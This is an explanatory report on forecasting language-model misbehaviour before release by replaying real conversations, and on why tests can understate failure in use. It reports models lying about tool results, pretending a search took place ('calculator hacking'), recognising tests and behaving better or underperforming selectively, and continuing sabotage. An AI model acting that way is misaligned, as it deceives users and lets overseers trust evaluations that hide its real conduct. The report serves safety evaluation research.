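Held-out tasks usually still come from people who write tests. A harder check is to predict how often a system will misbehave in real use, release it, and count how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for several versions of the model behind ChatGPT.

Their method replays real conversations:

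1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. What remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader, itself a language model, label each reply for every known kind. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
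5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Each prefix is in effect a task drawn from real use and run once, so the method estimates the average failure rate over users' requests but not how much that rate varies from one request to another. The comparison doesn't detect failures that the grader always misses, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome.

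OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with the users' identities removed. It tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to lying about tool results. Most occurred fewer than 100 times per 100,000 replies. The paper reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

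The main comparison is with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 at a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

Those percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. The cases come from three releases and include only disallowed content, because Challenging Prompts doesn't cover the other behaviours. Three of the six errors Challenging Prompts made were about extremist content, where it had found no failures in any version and so could not detect a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all the tracked behaviours that changed this much, the simulation was right 84%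 of the time.

### The test that the simulation failed

Williams and colleagues had preregistered a stricter test for one release, GPT-5.4. They predicted that the simulation would have a better average log score than a baseline that assumes every rate stays the same as the previous model's. It didn't (p = 0.66). The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but some of its errors were large. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

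| Behaviour | Previous model | Simulated forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three. But the error on fabricated facts worsened the average more, because the log score gives more weight to common behaviours. Excluding only fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead.

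The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which group a behaviour will be in. The simulation is probably most useful as a warning that a behaviour's rate is about to change.

The history of this test shows why it is important to freeze predictions properly. The team registered its first forecasts in March 2026, then improved the method after the release and registered new ones in April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found that they had entered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the baseline look worse than it was. They also corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. The corrections raised the p-value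 against the previous-rate baseline from 0.20 to 0.66. The simulation still beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own real conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between the replayed replies and the real ones must come from the environment. Comparing this replay with the replay of the previous model's conversations shows the effect of the different messages.

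The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect they generated the replies with different software from what the live service uses, and say they have since fixed this.

Forecasts also depend on when the input conversations took place. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although system prompt updates may explain part of this. Newer conversations would probably give better forecasts than the long historical window the team used.

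Calculator hacking also provides the main evidence that the method can find unknown problems, though it is a single, fairly common behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and in a retrospective analysis the automated search found it in the simulated replies. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so estimating the rates of rarer failures requires the tail extrapolation described earlier.

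### What remains open for agents

The forecasts above are for a single chat reply. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and each depends on files, websites and earlier actions. A developer can't test an unreleased agent on live systems, because the test could cause the harm the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed a third model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had it pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50%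 expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that the simulated sessions look real to that model. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. They then used the sessions to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour, and predicted more misbehaviour than GPT-5.4 had shown in most categories. But they don't report how often GPT-5.5 misbehaved in those categories after deployment, so the decisive check for agents is missing. The original session is also less helpful when the new agent takes a very different route, which seems likely when it is much more capable.

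An operator that has never used an agent has no sessions to replay. It could start with records of how its staff did the work, but nobody knows how accurate forecasts based on those records would be.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older versions of ChatGPT. Using 100,000 of these conversations, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also used the public data to predict which of two models would misbehave more, and were right in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

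Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments*, extended this to five models and 19 behaviours and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 10,000, but not to tell whether a 20% improvement is real. Outsiders usually have to grade replies without seeing the model's internal reasoning, but this raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

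The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times those for other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6-fold for misaligned behaviour as a whole, since those six make up most of that group. It is still plausible that the forecasts were worse for agents' work, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

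### Why use can differ from the test

All predictions from a suite assume that the tested tasks and the tasks in use are exchangeable. Several things can break this assumption, and their effects differ.

| Difference between test and use | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the test | Failure rate usually too low |
| Tools, data or budgets change | More uncertain, and too low if the agent can now reach more risky steps |
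| Users change what they ask for | More uncertain, and too low if they hand over riskier jobs |
| Attackers choose the task | Failure rate too low |

Evaluators can widen the prediction interval to allow for the extra uncertainty in moving from test to real use. Suppose this move typically doubles or halves the odds of failure, with both equally likely. This adds a variance of about 0.48 on the log-odds scale to the tau² and SE² in the prediction-interval formula. For the invented data, the interval widens from 3%–74% to 2%–82%. But if failure is consistently more likely in use than in the test, widening the interval leaves its centre too low, and adding test tasks only makes the evaluator more confident in that low rate.

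#### Models that recognise tests

Current models can easily tell most tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It could often recognize tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. These figures measure what GPT-5.2 could work out when asked, not whether it thought it was being tested during the task. It explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1% to 27% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.02% of real conversations.

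It is less clear whether this changes behaviour. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026) found that telling models about the evaluation made them distort information less and take fewer risky paths. It also made them slightly more likely to underperform selectively, which would make a dangerous capability look weaker. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting results. In one study, adding or removing explicit thoughts about being tested hardly affected open-weight models' answers. In others, such thoughts made one model refuse more often and reduced covert actions. Training on documents that describe how tests work also made models score as safer, even when the models never mentioned being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

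Developers and testers draw different conclusions about what evaluations show. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, was more pessimistic. According to the AI publication Transformer, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The UK AI Security Institute urges caution about its own tests of whether models continue an act of sabotage already under way, in which Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

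The bias can be large. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its test runs, but recognises 60% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. It must therefore fail half of the runs it doesn't recognise. If it mistakes real work for a test 5% of the time, its failure rate in use will be about 48%. This example is close to a worst case, but the failure counts alone wouldn't reveal the bias. Comparing how often the agent recognises tests and real work, as OpenAI did, at least shows whether such a bias is possible.

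#### Changed tools and changed users

Test environments are usually simpler than real ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour, of which 34 run in a sandbox and 26 restrict the agent's tools. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of tests that understate what agents can do. In some tests, tool errors caused at least half of the failed tasks. In cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as their budgets grew by orders of magnitude. An operator with better tools and a larger budget would get a more capable, and possibly more dangerous, agent than the one the evaluators tested.

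A test that checks only whether the agent finished the job can also miss harm. Kirgis and colleagues mention customer-service agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. They recommend reading the full record of what an agent did, which also helps show whether the test and the real job involve the same risky steps.

Users also adapt to a new agent. If it handles simple refunds well, staff may start giving it disputed ones. For GPT-5.4, the largest input-related error was about 2.5-fold, which is reassuring, but that release was a modest update to a chat model. Williams and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

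#### Adversaries

Attackers look for tasks the agent fails, rather than sending it a random sample. In the beta-binomial fit to the invented data, about 14% of new tasks have a failure rate above one half. If an attacker tries ten random tasks, there is a 78% chance that at least one has a failure rate this high, and the attacker can then repeat that task. Neither the average failure rate of 20% nor an interval for one randomly drawn task measures this risk, so an operator who expects attacks needs red-teaming aimed at the worst tasks.

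### Whether agent rankings carry over to new tasks

Many companies choose an agent from a leaderboard, hoping that the best agent on public tasks will also be the best on theirs. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) checks this using a contest on maintaining industrial equipment. Teams improved either an agent's planning or how it carried out a fixed plan, always with the same language model. Teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden ones about kinds of equipment not in the public set.

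| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In execution, the public ranking didn't predict the hidden one. The leader fell from 73% to 45%, while two teams rose from 45% to 64%. But with only 11 scenarios, each of these changes amounts to two or three scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 15 points, which could hide a real relationship. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) puts the 95% interval for the execution correlation at roughly −0.64 to +0.45 and calls the result only suggestive.

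*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes judging agents by *predictive validity*, or how well their ranking on known tasks predicts their ranking on new ones. It suggests three tests of increasing difficulty: randomly held-out scenarios, an entire held-out category of equipment, and reworded or cluttered versions of known scenarios. Its argument that current leaderboards are inadequate holds only if correlations are below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. The paper also cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six agent benchmarks, but acknowledges that the evidence so far is too limited to confirm its position.

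Correlations from a handful of agents can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety benchmarks on models released in 2024 and 2025. Across seven models, the correlation between completing few harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour in transcripts was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, it was +0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

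The safety benchmarks still ranked the 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, but the second-worst on InjecAgent, which tests whether they obey instructions hidden in the data they read. The two benchmarks measure different risks, so both rankings can be correct. Tests that measured similar things agreed better. After adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of harmful requests, although the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. A good safety score is therefore some evidence about new tasks with the same risk, but much weaker evidence about tasks with a different risk.

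Rankings are more reliable when the agents are new and the tasks stay the same. When Ndzomga used shortened benchmarks to rank agents released later, the best methods' rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with those from the full benchmarks. For agents with a new scaffold on Online Mind2Web, the rank correlation was also above 0.90, but the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average.

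Judging risk requires the actual failure rate, not just a ranking of agents. In the planning half of the industrial contest, the ranking carried over reasonably well, but the average score fell by 11 points on unfamiliar equipment. A company that picked the public winner might well have chosen a good agent but badly underestimated how often it would fail.
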